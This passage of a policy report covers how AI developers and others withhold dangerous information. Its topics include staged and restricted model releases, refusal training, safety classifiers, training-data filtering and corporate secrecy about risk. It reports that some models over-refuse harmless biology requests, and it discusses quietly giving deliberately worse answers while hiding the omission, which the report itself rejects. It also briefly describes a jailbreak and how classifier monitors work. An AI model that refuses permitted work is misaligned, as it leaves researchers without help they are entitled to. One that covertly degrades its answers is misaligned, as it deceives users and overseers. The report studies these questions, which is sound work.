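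The team handled the weakness much as security researchers handle a software flaw. It privately told the makers of the screening software, helped them develop and install improvements, and published after two years. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the changes greatly improved detection of the altered proteins most likely to work, although some still got through.

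The paper describes the problem and the repair in general terms, while a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds the sensitive data and code. Microsoft and IBBIS sorted this material into tiers by how much harm it could do. Applicants must give their identity, institution and research purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the need is legitimate. Approved applicants sign an agreement, including a promise not to pass the material on, before they receive anything. IBBIS can release material to everyone when the danger has passed, and another organization will take over if IBBIS closes.

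This arrangement has much of what the earlier cases lacked. The NSABB could not find an agency to run managed access in 2012, and in the botulinum case the discoverer decided which of his competitors could check his work. The Microsoft researchers let an outside body decide who could check theirs, as Keim had recommended. Managing access is also easier here than it would have been for H5N1, because DNA companies need the improved software more than the raw data, and they received the improvements before publication.

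There appear to be no public figures on how many researchers have applied to IBBIS, how many it has approved or how long they waited. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee is helping legitimate scientists or turning them away as Arnon did. IBBIS could publish the numbers without revealing anything about the data.

Some biosecurity specialists want similar tiers for the biological data that developers use to train AI models, as an alternative to leaving the data out of training. Yassif, of the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that protection should increase with the risk instead of being all or nothing. She considers it an open question whether controls on data about human pathogens would be enough or would have to cover much more of biology. Broader controls would require far more researchers to apply for access, and the anthrax and Ebola figures suggest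 that even rules for a short list of organisms can make research considerably more expensive.

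## AI models held back from release, from GPT-2 to Project Glasswing

AI developers can restrict access to a whole model, much as IBBIS does with its data on DNA screening. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, which wrote fairly coherent paragraphs of English, and Anthropic did it in 2026 with a model that found flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

### GPT-2, released in four stages

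On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the training data, the training code, and the full model's 1.5 billion weights (also called parameters), the numbers it had learned.

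OpenAI knew some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. In May it decided to release larger versions in stages and share the withheld ones with selected partners.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
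| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

The partners used the time to study the risks. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A team at the Middlebury Institute adapted the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the half-size version's 6.72, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged it could not know of every threat.

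By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, planned to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish theirs. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the computing cost at about $50,000 and noted that the two students had never worked on language models before.

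Their copy was public by the end of August, so OpenAI's secrecy kept a full-size model from the public for about six months. One group's decision to publish was enough to end that secrecy, as with Joliot's paper in 1939. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting the text they generate.

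Many AI researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and making its work harder to verify, while policy specialists mostly welcomed the attempt to set norms. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, similarly argued that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to create them. Huyen's view fits the evidence best. The lack of known misuse suggests that GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI feared, but it is weak evidence about later models that are far more capable.

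### Claude Mythos Preview goes to defenders first

AI companies later wrote their own rules for holding models back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, and that nine of those policies set conditions for halting a release.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came from its skill at programming and reasoning. It had found thousands of serious flaws and written many working exploits, mostly without human guidance. One flaw was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

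Anthropic withheld the model but published its test scores, technical details of some flaws that had already been patched, and a 244-page model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the card was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling to the public.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it for defence, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic monitored these partners for misuse but did not block their requests.

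On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose organizations whose software was so widely used that a successful attack on it could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organization also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

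Anthropic set no end date for the restriction but said it would offer models this capable more widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. About nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Claude Fable 5, which had such safeguards. The versions without the full safeguards, sold under the Mythos name, remain restricted as of December 2026, but since October any security team has been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

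### How much time the restriction bought

In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months and warned that some might release them without safeguards. OpenAI was already testing a rival, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that month, according to Catenaa (2026), though this does not show that the two companies' models were equally capable.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from late 2026, offers better evidence. On a hacking benchmark called CyScenarioBench, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. The comparison is rough because each company's models faced different tasks. But Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos Preview, so OpenAI had probably matched Mythos Preview within eight months of its announcement, and possibly within two.

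The date when attackers get a similar model matters more than the date when a second careful company does, because the second company does not put the public in much more danger. Attackers could get one, for instance, if a developer releases it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether or when an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview. The time gained was also useful only if people used it to repair software, and most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched in November.

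The form of secrecy has also changed. The public can use Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic now relies on its safeguards to keep the public from using the model's most dangerous abilities.

### The US government decides who gets access

Two days before a US government directive led Anthropic to shut off its newest models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Dario Amodei's view that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials used export controls on 12 June to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Noqta (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both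 models for everyone.

The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, which amounted to asking Fable to read a program's code and fix any flaws. Defence is hard to separate from attack here because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it saw had found only minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that more than 100 security researchers objected to the ban, saying it was obstructing defensive work.

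On 26 June officials allowed Anthropic to redeploy Mythos 5 to a limited group. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put the group at around 100 US organizations. Officials lifted the controls on both models four days later. Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how to release current and future models.

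OpenAI faced similar pressure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Officials would reportedly approve customers one by one.

Under the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, developers could choose whether to let officials help select early users. Ten days later, officials were deciding who could use a model already on sale. Anthropic accepted that the government should have this power but wanted the law to set out a process based on technical facts. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak, but its complaint about the process was fair, because even an official who classifies a document has to be able to describe the damage its release could do.

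### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most advanced) and had pushed back some launches. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the company's misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause will last until Anthropic improves them. Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

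Pausing releases makes sense if a public model's safety depends on its classifiers. But an unreleased model can still cause harm inside the company or if someone steals it. Anthropic said it had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its controls. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's plans a step in the right direction but too small, and argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible.

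### Whether the warnings are marketing

Other critics think companies exaggerate the danger to sell their products. In a 2019 tweet collected by Packt Hub, the AI researcher Mark Riedl called GPT-2 a "win-win-win for OpenAI", partly because withholding the model made it seem more impressive while preventing anyone from replicating it. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post about the government's 2026 restrictions, argues that a product supposedly too dangerous for anyone to have will seem very valuable when it goes on sale.

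Anthropic had money at stake. The day before it expanded Glasswing, it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the sale raised $81 billion in November, the largest such offering on record. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose about 7% when trading opened after Amodei announced the delays.

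The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delays to cost Anthropic much, although one morning's trading is not enough to isolate their effect. Nor does the rise show that the danger was invented. Outside security firms had confirmed that most of the flaws they checked were real, though maintainers often rated them less severe than Claude did. The accusation of marketing fits GPT-2 better, because OpenAI found no strong evidence of the misuse it had feared.

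In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) wrote that Anthropic warns the public about AI's risks even when this brings accusations of hype. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) added that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also wrote that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, so that those companies will copy it.

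So publicity is openly part of Anthropic's strategy, and a warning can be both sincere and good for business. Restraint that loses a company money is better evidence of sincerity than a warning. The shutdown in June isn't such evidence, because the government ordered it. Anthropic's decision to keep its best model off the general market for nine weeks is more persuasive, though the attention may have made up for some of the lost sales.

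### Large firms and friendly countries

The ten companies among Glasswing's launch partners are all large and American, and three of them (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) also sell access to Anthropic's models. The June expansion extended access to more countries, but TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* describes them as friendly to the United States, and none of the fourteen it names is in Africa or Latin America. The government then made access more unequal by shutting out all foreigners and readmitting American organizations first.

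Anthropic replies that it chose organizations by how many people depend on their software. This is a reasonable way to ration a scarce tool, because a hospital in Kenya benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, if the hospital installs the update. But the hospital gets no help with software that only it and its neighbours use. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, fewer than one in 500 of those.

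Access has since become easier, although Anthropic still decides which applicants qualify. The company gave $4 million to open-source security groups and invited maintainers to apply for access. The starting price for processing the same amount of text has fallen from $25 with Mythos Preview to $8 with Mythos 5.2.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model. Such a board could also reassure outside testers who fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. In April 2026, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing.

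### What outsiders can check

GPT-2's critics could test OpenAI's claims by building a copy for $50,000. Few outsiders could copy Mythos, but once Anthropic reports a flaw Mythos found, the software's maintainers can verify it without seeing the model. This makes Anthropic's claims about hacking easier to check than most claims of secret danger.

It is much harder to verify that no rival could have found the same flaws, or that a classifier is too weak for a model to go on sale. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic let the US and British governments and several private organizations test its safeguards, and it says that none found a method that broadly defeated them. The testing for governments is partly confidential. Model cards also have limits. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to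 include and omit".

Amodei proposes having outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. METR already does this at Anthropic. These evaluators could test the classifiers behind the November pause and report whether they are as weak as Anthropic says, without publishing the requests that get past them.

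## AI systems that refuse to answer or were never taught

A developer that sells a model to the public can still withhold some of what the model could tell people. It can train the model to decline dangerous requests, run a second program that blocks dangerous exchanges, or remove dangerous text from the model's training data. Much of the burden falls on people with good reasons to ask about viruses, toxins and software flaws.

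### Training a model to decline

Developers usually train a model to refuse after it has learned from most of its training text. They write rules about what the model should decline and collect example requests, including harmless ones that look dangerous. The model writes answers, people or other models grade them against the rules, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After enough rounds, the model usually declines new requests that resemble the forbidden ones.

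A model can also give a partial answer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in September 2025 the company added to its rules a style called safe completion, in which the model gives as much help as it safely can. Someone who asks about a dangerous bacterium might learn the symptoms and treatment of the disease it causes but not how to grow the bacterium in quantity.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes this kind of training as a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model keeps.

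### Classifiers that block an exchange

Anthropic's misuse classifiers work alongside the model. In November 2026, Dario Amodei judged them too weak for more capable models. To build the first version of the classifiers, Anthropic wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content and used them to generate training examples. The rules allowed help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

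Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains how the second version works. While Claude writes an answer, a simple program called a probe reads the model's internal activity. This takes almost no extra computation because the model produces that activity anyway. If the probe flags something suspicious, a larger classifier examines the request and the answer together, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block the exchange. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because it can't refuse anything by itself. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this use of a small, fast check before a larger one to a 2001 method for finding objects in images.

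| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Harmless requests refused because of the classifiers | 0.38% | 0.05% |

Anthropic measured the 0.05%, or one harmless request in 2,000, over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most people never ask about anything close to a weapon, so the average is a poor guide to how specialists are affected. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary chemistry questions and 26% of very hard ones. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones were not capable enough at advanced chemistry to identify what was dangerous.

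### Removing text before training

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether they could keep a model from learning dangerous biology at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using unfiltered text for some and filtered text for others.

The filter had up to two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which was about 8% of the main training data. In the full version, a small language model then checked the flagged documents, and only those it classified as dangerous were removed. In the last phase of training, the model cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training and is done only once, whereas a classifier uses additional computing power in every conversation.

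The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of dangerous biological knowledge, and they showed no apparent loss outside biology. When O'Brien and colleagues trained them on 300 million tokens of the missing material, they resisted learning it more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. This durability matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't run a classifier on somebody else's computer or recall a copy.

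But when the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage well. A model with web search might therefore recover much of what its developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model would add less. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can also explain what it finds.

The tests used quiz questions about biology and did not involve trying to make anything, and the models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones. One sample question concerned the mutations seen when H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Biosecurity advisers argued in 2012 about whether to publish those mutations. Journals have since published them, but a developer can still keep them from a model by filtering its training data.

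### How much help there is to withhold

Refusals protect the public only if answers would have helped someone do harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience tried tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models without safety classifiers.

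Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In a combined analysis, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

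AI helped much more with work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards, so refusals in 2025 kept little information from this group.

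The two results are compatible because planning and analysis depend heavily on information, while laboratory work also takes manual skill, which Aum Shinrikyo's biologists lacked. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial in which novices scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4, and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues note that such results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

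All these models date from 2025, and later ones are much more capable, so the laboratory result is a poor guide to what a novice could do with AI now. There is little newer evidence. In November 2026, the AI company Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, a rival model that was already available, by asking novices to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Beam helped them less, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but the trial was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work.

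Reflection used the comparison to judge how much danger Beam would add to what Kimi K3 already posed. This makes sense for a developer deciding on a single release, since refusing to answer achieves little if another model will answer. But if every developer compares itself with the least careful rival, none has a reason to be more careful than that rival.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more because they are closer to being able to do serious harm. Refusals also obstruct experts the most. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends piloting trials with experts, and advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. The advice is sound because a careful trial takes months and a new model can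 go on sale before it ends. But following it means companies will impose some restrictions before anyone knows whether they are necessary.

### What refusals cost biologists and security researchers

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse protein-design requests. It used 47 sets of three requests. Each set applied the same task to an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous microbe, and one from a toxin or a tightly controlled pathogen. In May 2026, the researchers put each request to 19 models five times. One model refused 0.1% of requests and another refused 94.6%.

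Refusing more often didn't make a model better at recognizing danger. Weidener and colleagues scored how well each model separated the most sensitive requests from the harmless ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, but ranked seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions, and it caught no more of the sensitive requests.

Anthropic's models refused far more often than other models, and 99.8% of their refusals fell into the same category. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals came from the system around the models and not from reasoning about each case. If so, Anthropic could reduce these refusals for approved biologists without training a new model.

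Some of the sensitive requests in this test could be for defensive work. One was for a protein that would bind tightly to a bacterial toxin, as an antitoxin does. A model can therefore get a perfect score by following the risk labels, even if some of its refusals don't make anyone safer.

Refusal rates also vary within one company. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports what happened when researchers gave three Claude models biological sequences to screen for danger.

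| Model | Refused to engage with toxins | Refused to engage with harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused only slightly more toxins than Opus 4.8 but almost six times as many harmless sequences. Even Opus 4.8's lower rate of refusing harmless sequences can be a serious problem for an unattended research program, because one refusal can stop the whole job. If a job had ten steps, each with an independent 6.6% chance of refusal, about half of all runs would fail.

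Better settings seem possible. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) evaluated six arrangements of safeguards for signs of risk and for the burden on legitimate users, and two passed. It measured risk using test questions, so the results don't show that either arrangement would prevent an attack.

AI systems also refuse requests from security researchers, but published refusal rates for their everyday work are harder to find. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests AI agents on security tasks, stops an attempt at the first refusal it detects and scores what the agent has done by then. A defender whose agent refused partway through an urgent repair would likewise lose the rest of the work.

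### Letting approved users past the refusals

Companies try to reduce this burden by checking who is asking, as Anthropic does before it gives security teams its Mythos models. OpenAI's *Changelog* says that since August 2026 the company has offered approved defenders two tiers of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for work that the system's owner has explicitly authorized. OpenAI recommends starting with Blue for most defensive work.

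OpenAI began offering biologists a model called GPT-6 Rosalind Research on 30 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the conditions for access. OpenAI must approve both the organization and the individual users, and approval for its less restricted Discovery product does not count. The model is off by default in large companies' accounts.

These programmes suit a drug company or university better than a retired microbiologist, a student or a small laboratory in a country the developer knows little about. An impostor with a plausible employer may also get in. Tiered access to biological data has the same problems, but with an AI system the developer can watch how an approved user behaves and withdraw access later.

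Vetting users can't restore knowledge that a model never had. To get around this, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a model on its own computers could train it without the dangerous material, keep that material in a separate library, and let the model consult it only for trusted users. This would make use of a weakness they found in filtering, which is that a model can still use whatever text it receives.

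### Two rulebooks for hazardous questions

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly has Claude weigh the considerations in each case, though it also lists some things Claude should never do. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* gives an example. If someone asks which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, Claude should assume good intent and answer, because the information prevents accidents. If someone asks for instructions for making such a gas at home, Claude should be more hesitant. Far fewer people need step-by-step instructions, though the chemistry may be nearly the same.

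OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies somewhat more on fixed limits, and forbids helping to create biological, nuclear or cyber weapons in any deployment. It allows wide discussion within such limits. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) says that no idea is inherently off limits, but rules out detailed instructions for building a bomb. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules from defaults that users may change, and explains why the company does not want its models to decide for themselves what is good for society.

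The difference matters because millions of people use the same model. If Claude misjudges a kind of request, it may make the same mistake in every conversation, just as five laboratories would if they all relied on the same faulty risk assessment. A fixed rule spreads an error just as widely, but outsiders can read the rule and object to it. Judgement copes better with cases that nobody foresaw. OpenAI has also moved towards judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, calls for it in cases that instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of its new examples were too easy to help a model with hard cases.

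Anthropic's constitution, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, says Claude may keep its reasons for not helping to itself but should be "transparent about the fact that it isn't helping". It also must not give a deliberately worse answer while implying that this is its best. OpenAI's 2026 rules require models to be truthful about what they know and do, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), so a model that feigned ignorance would break those rules as well.

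### Open refusal and quietly worse answers

A developer worried about attackers might still prefer to have its model give a vague or subtly wrong answer without disclosing that it is doing so. An attacker who is openly refused learns that the question was a good one, and may rephrase it or try another company's model. An attacker who is given a bad recipe could waste months on it.

Quietly giving spoiled answers would waste the time of honest scientists as well as malicious ones, and there are far more honest ones. A scientist who is openly refused can consult a colleague, apply for trusted access or complain, but one who gets a quietly spoiled protocol may blame the reagents. In medicine or safety engineering, acting on a spoiled answer could hurt someone. The policy would also fail Kant's publicity test, which rules out policies that would be defeated by being made public.

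Partial answers make it harder to see what a system is withholding. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models hedged on the most sensitive requests but still gave some help. Such an answer is honest if it tells the user that something is missing. Counting refusals can't distinguish an honest partial answer from one that only looks complete, so evaluators would need to check both the content and whether the answer discloses the omission.

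O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach a model falsehoods by training it on altered biology texts. This worked no better than removing the dangerous documents, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous knowledge. On this evidence, developers have little practical reason to teach a model falsehoods instead of leaving the dangerous information out of its training.

If a subject was filtered out of a model's training data, the model can truthfully say it doesn't know the subject, but it may be unable to say that the omission was deliberate. Only the developer can tell users that. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

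### The same tools in the service of a state

These methods can also be used on subjects other than weapons. A government can have a developer train a model to decline questions about the government's leaders, block conversations about a protest, or leave a massacre out of the training data.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) measured refusals to answer questions about political figures. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about figures from other regions. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often when asked in Russian. Some of the counted refusals occurred only because the model had no information about the person. But Weidener and colleagues cite research by Pan and Xu, who found that models from China refused politically sensitive questions in Chinese substantially more often than models from elsewhere.

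General caution doesn't seem to explain this. In RefusalBench, which included six models from Chinese companies, a developer's home region did not predict how often its models refused biology requests. The comparison is indirect because the tests used different models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes a more direct test, with four Chinese and four American models and 58 pairs of political and non-political requests matched for severity. If the gap in refusal rates between the two countries' models is wider for the political requests, a general difference in caution can't explain why. Researchers can run this kind of test on models from any developer, including American ones, without the developer's permission.

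A state can censor openly, so publishing a rule isn't enough to distinguish protection from censorship. What the rule withholds matters more. Instructions for growing a pathogen are dangerous whoever is in power, but an account of an official's corruption mainly threatens that official. The US classification order bans secrecy meant to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, and developers could adopt the same ban for their models.

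OpenAI has promised to be open about its rules and any changes it makes to comply with local laws. Users could then see that a government had required the model to withhold an answer, even if the model could not give it. But the company could withdraw the promise, or a government could forbid it to disclose the changes.

Users are also safer from censorship when they can turn to a model from another company or country. Someone in Beijing who can reach a foreign model can ask it about topics the local one won't discuss. But a would-be attacker can also look for a model that will answer, so a single developer's refusals protect people less when users have this choice.

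## What AI companies and governments keep secret about AI risks

AI developers know a lot about the dangers of their own products from test results, unpublished research, incident records and unreleased models, and governments now know some of this too. Part of this information would help attackers, just as a recipe for a pathogen mostly helps someone who wants to grow it. That makes it easy to cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for hiding the rest, such as the result of a failed safety test, which mostly helps people who are deciding whether to trust the company that ran it.

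### Lessons from tobacco and weedkiller

Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe four practices that keep evidence of risk from the people who need it.

1. A company can influence what research gets done and how, for example by skipping a test that might delay a product.
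2. It can control who sees the results, inside the company as well as outside.
3. It can shape how far people trust the evidence, for example by casting doubt on an unwelcome study.
4. It can avoid acknowledging a risk, so that nobody can easily prove it knew.

Tobacco companies did most of this at once. When a widely read article linked smoking to cancer, they hired a public relations firm and set up a committee, supposedly to study tobacco's health effects. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) recounts that the companies' own research had already linked smoking to health risks. The industry also used a "College of Tobacco Knowledge" to train employees and allies to deliver its message. *INDRA* (2026), a paper on an AI tool for searching industry archives, found 2,936 documents on the college. The paper also traces how chemical manufacturers tried to suppress evidence that the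 weedkiller paraquat causes Parkinson's disease.

Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to share what they knew about the harms of smoking, but only after decades of illness. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) therefore recommends giving policymakers and outside experts access to AI companies' internal risk information. It warns that transparency alone is not enough, because companies can distort how the public understands evidence that is already available.

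Comparing AI companies to tobacco companies is unfair to AI companies in one way, because some of their leaders publicly warn about the dangers of their own products. But AI companies have more control over the evidence than tobacco companies had. Scientists could study smokers without a cigarette maker's permission, but nobody outside an AI company can test an unreleased model unless the developer allows it.

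### Safety research that companies don't publish

*On closed-door AI safety research* concludes that leading developers keep some safety research to themselves. The essay draws on published accounts and conversations with current and former employees. Its author is confident that this happens but much less sure why.

Accounts differ on how freely AI companies publish safety research. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that the company did not publish most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher there, thought it did publish most of its research on existential risk, but added that colleagues might feel more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had met pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers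 about generative AI, and that former researchers described the company as cautious about publishing papers that might help rivals or make Google's models look bad. Two Anthropic researchers described more freedom, though they said teams weigh the value of publishing against the effort.

According to the essay, ordinary reasons probably explain most of the unpublished work. Good papers take a lot of effort, and much safety engineering consists of small improvements. Some results, such as a working jailbreak, would help attackers. But a company might also keep a safety technique secret to sell the only safe product, or hide one that is too expensive to use so that critics can't ask why it isn't using it. A former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish work that described a problem without a solution. If that is common, companies are holding back the research that outsiders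 could help with most.

All this evidence comes from a handful of personal accounts, most of them from 2025, and nobody can tell from them what share of safety research stays unpublished. When companies don't share this research, they repeat one another's work, and one company may release a model without a safeguard that a rival has already invented.

In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The public description of the agreement doesn't appear to include methods for dealing with those capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues in an issue brief on information sharing and incident reporting that such channels should have a precisely defined scope. Companies will probably be more frank in a narrow channel, but the public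 can't see what they share there.

### What public reports leave out

Most of the world's largest companies do not publicly acknowledge any AI risks, according to *Unmitigated?* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a company that quietly manages its risks from one that ignores them. Companies that disclose risks get little credit and may attract criticism.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) examined annual reports and found a widening gap between how much companies write about AI risk and the quality of what they disclose. Boards may not yet know enough to be specific, in which case the reports may improve on their own. Or companies may be vague on purpose, because specific statements could expose them to lawsuits or alarm investors. In that case, regulators may have to step in. Both studies cover large companies in general, so they are only an indirect guide to AI developers.

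Leading developers publish a lot about AI risk, but their public reports can still leave out something important. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that Anthropic showed to METR, the nonprofit evaluator. In the private version, Anthropic gave a best estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

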